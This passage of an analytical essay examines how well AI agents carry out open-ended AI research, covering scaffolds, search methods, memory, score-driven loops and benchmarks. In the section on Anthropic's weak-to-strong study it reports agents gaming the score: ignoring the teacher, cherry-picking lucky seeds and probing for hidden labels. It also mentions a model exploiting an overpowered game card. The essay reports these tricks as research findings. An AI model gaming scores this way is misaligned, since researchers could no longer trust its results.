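| Instructions | Hasty or careless work | Acknowledged the rules early and broke several later |
| Memory (compressed record, log, files) | Forgotten rules and results | Kept a log but still lost track of instructions |
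| Subagents | Fixation on one approach | Used them for many jobs but rarely for a fresh start |
| Reviewers | Weak evidence, inflated claims | Got sound objections and answered with caveats |
| Budget monitor | Wasted time and money | Checked it often and left over half the model credit unspent |
| Search over alternatives | Early commitment | Had no set procedure and chose the next step themselves |

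### The rerun in Codex

Kirgis and colleagues use the term "scaffold overhang" for an ability that a model has but cannot show because of a broken tool or a missing instruction. To check for this, they repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, using the "ultra" setting, in which the model coordinates subagents.

The new set-up included remedies for two of the earlier failures. Nearly all the instructions were in one file that the agent read on every turn, so it could not lose them when the scaffold compressed its record. An outer loop checked the budgets whenever the agent stopped. If time and money remained, another copy of GPT-5.6 Sol read the paper and filled in a NeurIPS review form, and the loop sent the agent back to work with that review.

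The agent then made the opposite mistake and spent its full $3,000 budget in just over two days, about seven times as fast as the earlier TabPFN agent, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying one hypothesis after another and began larger tests of a candidate only when little was left. The last few hundred dollars paid for a couple of rounds of writing, and the draft had misformatted figures and no appendices. The experiments were again too small, and the paper contained no new contribution.

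The one clear improvement was that this agent found and used a dataset in which the population had really changed, while the Opus 4.8 agents had worked almost entirely with artificially distorted data. It also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly.

The rerun also shows what might happen if a scaffold forced an agent to start over. GPT-5.6 Sol began the question with no memory of the earlier failures and still ended with a negative result. This is only one restart, but it makes it less likely that the first TabPFN agent failed merely because it could not abandon its initial conclusion.

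### More reasoning, and a repair by Claude Fable 5

An easier way to get more from a model is to let it reason longer before each step. In the two dry runs without reasoning, the agents skimmed the literature, wrote papers that were nearly impossible to follow, and submitted them after a few days. In the main runs, with reasoning set to extra high, the agents reviewed the literature thoroughly, wrote better, and worked until closer to the deadline, but the failures in research judgment remained.

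This comparison probably overstates the effect of reasoning, because the team also revised the scaffold between the dry runs and the main runs. Kirgis and colleagues tentatively expect further gains from more reasoning within each model call, but not from more days or a larger budget. They could not test the highest reasoning setting because the agents often timed out with it.

Kirgis and colleagues also tried to automate repairs to the scaffold. They gave Claude Fable 5 the dry-run results, the full log and OpenClaw's documentation, and asked it to edit the scaffold to prevent the same failures. Fable 5 gave too much weight to single events in the log, made sweeping changes in response, and swapped rules and heuristics without addressing the main problems. The research agents had made much the same mistakes with their experiments. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5's abilities in AI research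 may have affected this task too, so an unrestricted model might have done better.

### What a handful of runs can rule out

The two main runs and the rerun all used general-purpose scaffolds, so they do not rule out that a scaffold designed for research would do much better. Three runs are also too few to estimate precisely how often the tested scaffolds fail. If the runs were independent, an agent with a true success rate of 63% would fail all three about 5% of the time (0.37³), so three failures are just about compatible with a success rate that high.

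The logs are stronger evidence than this count because they show how each project went wrong and that two models made many of the same mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which an agent with a similar OpenClaw set-up and an older model, Opus 4.6, built and published an iPhone app by itself. OpenClaw can therefore support a long project, at least when the goal is clear.

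But the fit between model and scaffold matters. In an early pilot, GPT-5.3 Codex could not use OpenClaw effectively, so the team switched to Opus 4.8. The team refined the OpenClaw set-up several times and put less work into the Codex one, so GPT-5.6 Sol may be capable of better results than it achieved. No run used a scaffold that controls which experiments the agent runs next.

### Searching over experiments

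Both Opus 4.8 agents dropped good ideas after one small test. A search procedure can prevent this by keeping alternatives open and deciding when to return to them. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe such a procedure in The AI Scientist. An earlier version of the system built each experiment on the one immediately before it, while the current version grows a tree in which every node is one version of the experiment, with its code and results. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the search works as follows:

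1. The system writes and runs a version of the experiment. If the code crashes, it adds a corrected version to the tree.
2. A language model compares the versions that ran, looking at their scores, the course of training and the quality of the plots. The system extends the most promising one.
3. To check whether a result was luck, the system repeats the experiment with other random seeds and combines the results.
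4. The best version becomes the starting point for the next stage. There are four stages, from a preliminary investigation and the tuning of settings to the main experiments and ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributes.

The repeated runs would have helped the Princeton agents, because one outside reviewing tool had flagged a draft for basing its results on single cases. But The AI Scientist starts its tree search only after it has chosen an idea, so it searches for better experiments on that idea rather than for a better question.

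Lu and colleagues found that their Automated Reviewer gave papers higher scores when the system had more computing power. This reviewer matches human reviewers in overall accuracy but makes different mistakes. It accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, while the human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment wrongly accepted 17%. A scaffold that used it to decide when a paper was finished would often stop too early. People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage before the team submitted papers to the workshop, so the system was not yet selecting its own best work.

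Other tree searches choose the next node with a formula. A common one, called UCT, gives each option the value

average score + c · √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of experiments spent on that option, N is the number spent on all the options together, and c sets how strongly to favour neglected ones. Suppose an agent has run ten experiments on idea A, with an average score of 0.60, and two on idea B, with an average of 0.50. With c = 0.5, A gets a value of 0.85 and B gets 1.06, so the next experiment goes to B. An option with no experiments has an infinite value. The formula would therefore have made the Personas agent try the two methods that it dropped untested.

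Sophisticated search does not reliably beat simple search. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, all with the same model, the same code editor and 100 experiments per run. The tree search from The AI Scientist improved the starting score by an average of 0.193, where 1 is the full distance between the worst and best possible scores. A simple hill-climber improved it by 0.192, and the agent based on UCT, another tree-search method, came last.

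The hill-climber did well on tasks where small changes often helped, and got stuck where most changes failed. Zou and colleagues therefore built an agent that starts as a hill-climber and switches to several parallel branches when its score stops rising. It beat all six other agents. An open-ended project has no such score, but a scaffold could switch after several bad reviews in a row. The TabPFN agent's unspent credit would have paid for a second project of the same size.

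### When a low score hides a good idea

A search guided by scores can repeat the Princeton agents' mistake of rejecting an idea because its first test went badly. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (Juneja, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which may at first score below an older design because nobody has tuned it. The search will then keep refining the older design.

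Their system, ARTS, gives the choice to a reasoning model called the scientist. Before choosing a node, the scientist can read its code, training curves and error messages to find out why it scored as it did. In one example, it extended a node that scored only 0.10 because the model in that experiment had not trained long enough, and the next version scored 0.55. The scientist also has to list several hypotheses with probabilities, and a separate program draws one at random. Without this step, the scientist mostly proposed small adjustments to the learning rate. A second model writes the code and is told to implement the hypothesis as given, because otherwise it substituted its own ideas.

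Across 22 tasks, ARTS improved the average normalised score by 15.3% over the leading alternatives and did best on 16. The system combines several changes, so this figure alone doesn't show how much reading logs contributed. It does suggest that a scaffold can make a model diagnose a failed experiment before abandoning the idea, which is one of the abilities the Princeton agents lacked. However, all 22 tasks had a numerical score that eventually showed when a diagnosis was wrong.

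### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

Some systems let agents search for a better scaffold as well. Kirgis and colleagues list the Darwin Gödel Machine, which builds a branching archive of coding agents that modify their own code. It chooses which agents to keep by their scores on two programming benchmarks, though some parts of the search process stay fixed. AIDE², from the company Weco, similarly changes an experiment-running agent's tools and instructions, tests each change on separate benchmarks, and keeps the changes that score better.

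Fable 5 had no such test when it edited the Princeton scaffold, so it could only read the logs and guess which changes would help. With a benchmark, it could have discarded many of the bad guesses, but the nearest equivalent for open-ended research is a shadow evaluation, which takes six days and needs an expert to grade the result.

Testing a revised scaffold would also take many runs. Suppose one scaffold succeeds on 10% of research questions and a revised version on 30%. To detect this difference reliably by the usual statistical standards, a team would need about 60 runs of each version. At $3,000 per run, the model calls would cost about $360,000, which a large AI company could easily pay. But experts would also have to grade 120 papers for this one comparison, and a self-modifying scaffold makes many comparisons. AI reviewers could grade the papers instead, but the scaffold would then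 evolve to fit their judgments, including the mistaken ones.

### Memory on long projects

Memory is the part of the scaffold that has improved most visibly since the Princeton test. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four older research attempts with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, in which agents ran baseline experiments with settings that differed from their own plans. One agent failed to consult the early project files when it wrote its paper, and the draft read like a list of experiments with no motivation. To fix this, the team made Claude Code record its decisions at the end of every session. *EvoScientist* (2026) describes a more elaborate memory that extracts reusable strategies from past successes and failures and retrieves them for new proposals.

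Such notes help only if the agent writes down the right things. A scaffold that compresses a long record into a summary may drop the reason an earlier attempt failed, and the agent may then repeat the attempt. With OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a model released after the Princeton test, Codex gained an experimental feature that keeps notes across the whole project and lets the agent search the earlier record for a requirement or test result that the notes omit. OpenAI also trained the model to take in new requests without losing track of the original task.

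The same model shows how large scaffold overhang can be. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared two scaffolds on unfamiliar games without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other preserves the model's internal reasoning between steps and compresses long records with OpenAI's own method.

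| Reasoning effort | Score with notes only | Score with preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

More reasoning helped a lot when memory was poor but hardly at all when it was good, presumably because a model with poor memory spent much of its effort working out again what it had already understood. The difference between the scaffolds is a reason to be cautious about blaming a model for failures on long tasks. The Princeton agents, for example, lost their accumulated record each time the bug in OpenClaw occurred. But ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and goals. Every game also has a solution that people can find, whereas a research idea may simply be wrong.

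### Whether agents can learn from their own results

Even a perfect record may not be enough if the agent cannot learn from it as a person would. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* (May 2026) that today's models cannot. Lee had pasted nine paragraphs of an unpublished 2012 essay into ChatGPT, which named Lee as the author but could not give a specific reason. It had picked up Lee's style during training without being able to describe it.

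Lee calls this implicit knowledge and argues that people acquire it all the time, so scientists who run experiments gradually develop hunches about what the data mean. A language model acquires it only in training, after which its weights are frozen. During a project, it can use only the text in front of it, which for the leading models can be up to about a million tokens. Beyond that limit, Lee says, the agent has to rely on summaries and notes, which by definition leave out whatever the model cannot put into words. Lee compares this to filling a job with a different temporary worker each week, who starts by reading the last one's notes. Each has a general education but none of the hunches a permanent employee would have developed. Lee thinks fixing this will require at least an overhaul of agent scaffolds, and perhaps a different kind of model.

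A test published in July seemed to support Lee. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), agents played Earthborne Rangers, a complex and fairly obscure card-based game, up to 30 times in a row. They could take notes and knew that only the last fifth of the games would count. A near-expert player reaches about 20 of the 21 objectives. The agents' scores were far lower and stayed flat from the first game to the last.

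Better notes alone would not have closed the gap. When Epoch AI gave the agents written advice from an experienced player, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a later, more detailed guide helped more. The agents also handled "fatigue", which the game penalizes, poorly. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 took 2.1 points of it per round, compared with about 0.6 for a good player and 3.5 for random play, and did not improve with practice. They also tried few of the 32 basic deck types, although the practice games were free.

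By October, the newest models had begun to improve with practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures learning by comparing agents that play ten games with agents that play two, scoring each agent on the better of its last two games. In one set-up, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with the longer practice, and other leading models reached two to three more. The July agents' gains had been zero or negative. GPT-6 Astra now scores above the median human on average. According to Epoch AI's staff page *Benjamin Ou*, it got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, which the benchmark now bans. That trick fits into one line of notes, so it does not show that the model had developed hunches.

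These gains came mainly from better models. Changes to the scaffold had mixed effects. Letting the record grow longer before compressing it raised Fable 5's score by about 12 percentage points but lowered GPT-5.5's by about 13. An outside audit found that the agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and failed to correct contradictions in them. Epoch AI declined to make the agents tidy their notes because it wants to measure whether models do this unprompted, but a research scaffold could require it.

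Lee's argument also assumes that the weights stay frozen during a project, but they don't have to. Juneja and colleagues built a version of ARTS that keeps training its scientist while the search is under way. They used the small model Qwen3-4B and adjusted only a limited set of added weights. The training follows these steps:

1. The scientist looks at the tree of past experiments and proposes a group of next steps, each consisting of a node to extend and a hypothesis to test.
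2. The coding model carries out all of them and records their scores.
3. A proposal earns 1 point if its score reaches the top 30% of all scores so far. It earns 0 if it beats only the starting point, −0.2 if it falls below that, and −0.5 if the code never produces a valid score.
4. RL makes the better proposals in the group more likely, and all the new results join the tree.

The standard for a full point rises as results improve, so the scientist has to keep finding better experiments. On several tasks, the small model matched much larger ones at up to a fifth of their cost. One task was to steer an agent through mazes it could only partly see, which requires a network with memory. Ordinary search methods proposed such a network but dropped it when its early training was unstable. OpenAI's o3, which served as the scientist with its weights frozen, kept returning to the idea but lost track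 of it as the record grew. The small model, which had trained on the search itself, went back to the idea, refined it and got the best result.

This directly answers Lee, because the model absorbed experience into its weights without a new architecture. It is uncertain whether this would work in open-ended research. Each training step uses a group of experiments, which is practical when they are short but not when one takes nine hours on three GPUs, as the Personas agent's last attempt did. Every experiment also needs a score. Usually only the companies that own the leading models can retrain them this way.

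### Which failures a program can catch

Better scaffolds can most clearly fix problems that ordinary code can detect. A script can count a paper's pages and block submission if it is over the limit. A timer can enforce a 48-hour ban on writing, whereas the Princeton scaffold let a subagent lift the ban. Reserving a fixed budget for each stage would have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from spending the money for its larger tests on early exploration. The outer loop in Codex already keeps an agent from finishing early. As developers add such checks, instruction drift and bad budgeting should become much rarer, even if models never learn to plan their time.

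It is harder to stop agents from rejecting ideas too early. A scaffold can require several approaches, repeated runs and real-world data before an agent gives up on a hypothesis. But the right amount of evidence depends on the question, and an agent with poor judgment can meet the requirements with a superficial experiment. Scaffolds like ARTS, which make the model find out why a test failed, are more promising than fixed rules, though nobody has shown that they work on tasks without a score.

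Agents' failure to recognise the fatal objection in a review and find a new approach in response seems to be mostly a limit of the models. The Princeton scaffold delivered the right objections, and the Opus 4.8 agents had money and time to act on them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, and Fable 5 could not design a remedy. The main evidence against this view is the one project that succeeded in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. Its agents were testing a way to detect attempts to bypass a model's safety training. When the method did not work, they investigated why and found that better-trained models refuse in such consistent wording that the method fails. The resulting paper was accepted at a conference for AI-written research. People had chosen the idea, stepped in with prompts along the way and toned down the claims. But if models from 2025 could sometimes reframe a failed project with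 that much help, part of the ability already exists, and a scaffold might get models to use it more often.

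## Research that can be reduced to a score

AI companies could get around agents' weak judgment by turning research questions into scores that agents can improve step by step. An agent then doesn't need to know in advance which ideas are good, because it can try hundreds. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran 700 experiments in two days.

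Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, used such a loop to speed up the training of a small language model:

1. The system picks an earlier version of the training code from a database, along with some of the best versions and a few random ones.
2. A language model reads them with their scores and proposes a change.
3. The system runs the new code briefly and lets the model fix any crashes, then does a full training run.
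4. It stores the code with its score, and the next round begins.

After about 900 versions, training time had fallen from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds, mainly because one version stored the model's largest matrices in a less precise number format. To prevent cheating, the system overrode any changes to the test data or the loss formula.

A bad idea costs this loop only one experiment, so poor judgment does less damage than it did in the Princeton test.

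### Nine agents and two researchers

In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic used agents on an open problem in AI safety called weak-to-strong supervision. The task is to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, which stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by the "performance gap recovered",

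(a − w) / (s − w),

where w is the weak teacher's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and a is its accuracy after training with the weak teacher's help. If the teacher gets 60% and correct answers would bring the strong model to 80%, a method that reaches 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

The models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, sharing code and findings, recovered 0.97 in another five days. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including the training runs. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the same figures and adds that the best method also recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human result. The second-best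 method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse.

The comparison favours the agents because the two researchers only tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent their own and submit as many answers to the test as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the unlimited submissions effectively turned the test set into a validation set, so some of the 0.97 may come from fitting the test. The results on mathematics and coding are better evidence.

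The team also helped the agents by giving each one a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and recovered a little under 0.69. But more detailed guidance made them do worse. They performed better when they could begin with a small experiment than when the team prescribed a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing.

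When the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it was one that had recovered 0.78, so the best method may still work at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that the method failed because they used a simple way of reading the large model's preferences, but they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data.

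The agents found several ways to game the score, none of which the team had predicted:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher.
- On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, although the task was to learn this from the weak teacher.
- Some agents trained the same method with many random seeds and built on the luckiest result.
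- Some changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

The team detected and disqualified such entries, but the agents found new tricks when it patched the environment. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours.

Anthropic suggests that generating many more ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. This depends on how closely the score tracks what the researchers want. In the earlier bell-curve example, a perfect judge's pick from ten ideas was on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If a score correlates only 0.5 with real quality, the top scorer of a thousand ideas is on average about 1.62 standard deviations above the mean in real quality. Running a hundred times as many experiments with that score would therefore be barely better than having a perfect judge choose from ten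 ideas. Anthropic also expects the bottleneck to move from generating ideas to evaluating them, and designing a good evaluation is itself open-ended research.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, used a score that was harder to game. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

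For each failure, three to five benchmarks measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method had to work on every benchmark. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and one further benchmark remained hidden.

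The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In the full report, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, although Anthropic's summary says that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. The tests were too small to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

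Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on. Anthropic's headline figures for deception compare the agents' best method, which closed 85% of the gap, with the average human idea, which closed 20%. The agents' advantage over the best human idea was only 20%. The researchers also could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' best method was the best of about 150 attempts.

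A better-matched comparison tested whether human direction helps the agents. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own starting point. This fits the Princeton finding that agents' opening ideas are reasonable. It also suggests that agents can develop those ideas into good results by themselves when they have a good score to guide them.

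The methods were mostly conventional. On sycophancy, 98% used the same published technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When the team accepted only methods that a language model rated as novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. The new winner did at least as well on the benchmarks the agents were optimising, but worse in a separate audit with simulated conversations. On power seeking, the same rule produced a method that did much better in the audit. So the agents could produce more unusual ideas when required to, with mixed benefits.

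Cheating was rarer than in April, or harder to detect. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the 39 reran the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and none became a reported result.

The follow-up also got further with a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 training examples, while the released Opus 4.8 closes 72%. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising its score on the same audit that produced these figures, and Anthropic's own training presumably served other purposes too.

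### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, allows a comparison with years of human effort. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, examined the 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Ideas imported from elsewhere made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6 times. Most of the progress therefore required little invention. But the Muon optimizer, one of the inventions, was later used in far larger models such as Kimi K2, so the time it saved in the speedrun understates its value.

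The official history credits four of the records jointly to a person and an AI agent. METR rated all four shallow to moderate in depth, which was also typical of recent human records.

The AI company Prime Intellect let agents search on a much larger scale, in a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). The agents, running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did about 10,000 training runs and got down to 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. They relied heavily on methods that people published during the search, and the team intervened about 100 times. When the rules required every idea to be new, the agents did not improve on the baseline.

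Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, tested 18 models without internet access. They started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, though the human record had by then fallen to 2,600. The table shows the best run for each of six models.

| Model | Steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
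| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

The runs lasted from about one day for GPT-5.5 to almost nine days for Fable 5, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared the models at equal time, number of experiments or amount of text written. Two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after a day.

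Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. They differed mainly in how they handled experiments. Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one noisy test, or blamed an idea for a crash that their own code had caused, much as the agents in the Princeton test gave up on ideas too early. Stronger models repeated borderline tests with three random seeds and went back to rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tried combining changes that had each done harm alone, and found some pairs that helped. The best models are much better at deciding when to drop an idea, at least where a score soon reveals mistakes.

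Agents can still run out of improvements quickly on a problem people have already worked on for years. In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which a human researcher would achieve more than the agent for the same money. METR estimated that people need about $2,500 of labour to make NanoGPT training 1% faster. Starting from a March 2026 record, the agents had horizons of $0 to $3,000, so even the best sped up training by only about 1.2% before people became more cost-effective. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. METR did not test Fable 5. METR's scaffold also used GPUs inefficiently, though METR expects a more efficient one would not have changed the horizons much.

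### New ideas in mathematics

The strongest evidence that AI can find new approaches comes from mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, people have used AI to solve hundreds of open problems since September 2026, many of them decades old. One of the first results concerned the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Scientific American reports that an internal OpenAI model proved that the equations can "blow up", meaning they sometimes predict an infinite speed. Since nobody had published solutions to these problems, the models cannot simply have remembered them from training.

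In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community certified it within a day.

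In the account quoted by Zvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the direction came from a person, Alpöge. He was combining two ideas in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the full problem. Claude then took dozens of steps that astonished him. One key step was to chain together a very large number of theta lifts, a way of moving between different kinds of symmetric functions, to substitute for a tool that whole numbers lack.

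Mathematicians are still working out how new the ideas are. In the Hindustan Times, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full hypothesis, combined many things people had "toyed with" but never put together. Keating's first impression was that the proof of the full hypothesis works quite differently. The origin of an idea can also be disputed. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of tackling the Navier-Stokes problem after learning of a method that Buckmaster and Alpöge were using, which OpenAI denies.

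An earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis resembles the situation where the Princeton agents failed. According to Anthropic, an employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the problem. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When asked to try again, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. They ran thousands of numerical checks, reviewed one another's work, and eventually found a new result on a related problem. The model made the mathematical choices, but a person had to tell it to continue.

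People played a similar role when Claude found weaknesses in HAWK, a digital signature scheme. In a prompt quoted by Willison (2026), the researcher wrote that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". In other prompts, the researcher told the model not to switch to different targets and to look for something worth publishing. The researcher thus supplied the persistence and the standard of success that the Princeton agents lacked.

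These results have two plausible readings. The first is that the models are already creative and only need feedback. A proof checker only accepts or rejects finished steps, so the models must have some judgment of their own to choose which of 650 ideas deserves another day. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk whom Zvi quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that can be tested definitively, including improving AI.

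On the second reading, mathematics has most of what open-ended research lacks. Other people had already posed these problems and shown that they matter, and mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. An agent can also safely build a long argument on a proved lemma, whereas a machine learning result may not hold with a different dataset or random seed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

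The speedrun is evidence against the strong form of the first reading, because its agents had a fast and fairly reliable score and still produced no fundamentally new method. However, the mathematical results came from internal models that may be more capable than the public ones in the speedrun. The speedrun may also reward careful tuning more than invention, and Prime Intellect itself cannot tell whether the lack of novelty comes from the set-up or from the models. The mathematical results make it hard to argue that AI systems cannot find a new approach after the first ones fail, but they are much weaker evidence of whether these systems can choose a question or decide what would settle it.

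### How much of AI development has a score

METR notes that parts of AI research differ greatly in how cheaply anyone can check progress. The table builds on its examples.

| Part of AI development | How to check progress |
|---|---|
| Making a trained model run faster or more cheaply | Measure speed and cost, often within minutes |
| Further training for a specific skill | Run benchmarks after a short training run, and guard against gaming |
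| New methods for the first, largest stage of training | Test small models, but confirm at full scale for possibly millions of dollars |
| Changes that trade one goal off against another | Agree first on how much each goal is worth |
| Choosing goals, questions and tests | No score available beforehand |

Nobody has measured how much each row contributes to progress at the leading companies. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect quick progress where a clear signal exists, above all in efficiency, and say that companies already use agents productively for this. But they don't think that improving scores will lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress, partly because new bottlenecks appear as old ones disappear. For example, few people saw how important good RL training environments would be until models could use them. This is their judgment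 about AI development as a whole, and their two case studies don't test it.

The third row of the table matters most to this disagreement. METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the largest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the Transformer. A loop that tests every idea on a small model could discard such innovations. But small tests can also find important methods. Muon, for example, came out of a contest that used a tiny model and now helps train very large ones.

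Two further arguments support the opposing view. First, efficiency gains make training and model calls cheaper, which lets a company run more experiments of every kind, including open-ended ones. Second, the set of tasks with a usable score can grow. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly for this reason. If agents found a method that worked across many fields, developers could use it to train agents to evaluate progress on tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a research project. The methods found in April don't yet work that broadly, since one of the top two failed on coding and the only one tested on a production model made no measurable difference.

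## How fast the gap is closing and what sets the pace

OpenAI has published the most detailed record of how quickly agents are improving at real research work. It covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents, grouped by how long each would have taken a person. According to OpenAI's November report, the share that agents completed without help rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long.

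These percentages are estimates. For an earlier report in September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each session succeeded, and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. This probably removed much open-ended work, where success is hardest to establish. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI updated its method for the November figures and warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. That could bias the trend either way, since researchers may have learned to pick tasks that suit agents, or may now trust agents with harder ones.

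Success also depends heavily on the type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The three broad categories overlap with the specific tasks.

| Type of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
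| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The bottom rows show that agents lack more than judgment, since they still often fail at engineering inside a large company's own systems. The 29% also matters for how fast agents can improve, because somebody has to build RL environments before agents can practise research in them, and building these environments is one of the jobs agents do worst.

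Agents can do considerably more when a person steers them. In September, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

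Anthropic's figures have risen even faster, but they measure something different. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

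### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of agents' progress over a longer period. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists the three task sets behind the original measure, which are the research engineering tasks of RE-Bench, a broader set of software tasks and a set of short computer tasks. METR ran each model about eight times per task and fitted a curve to the results. The curve has roughly the form

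p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

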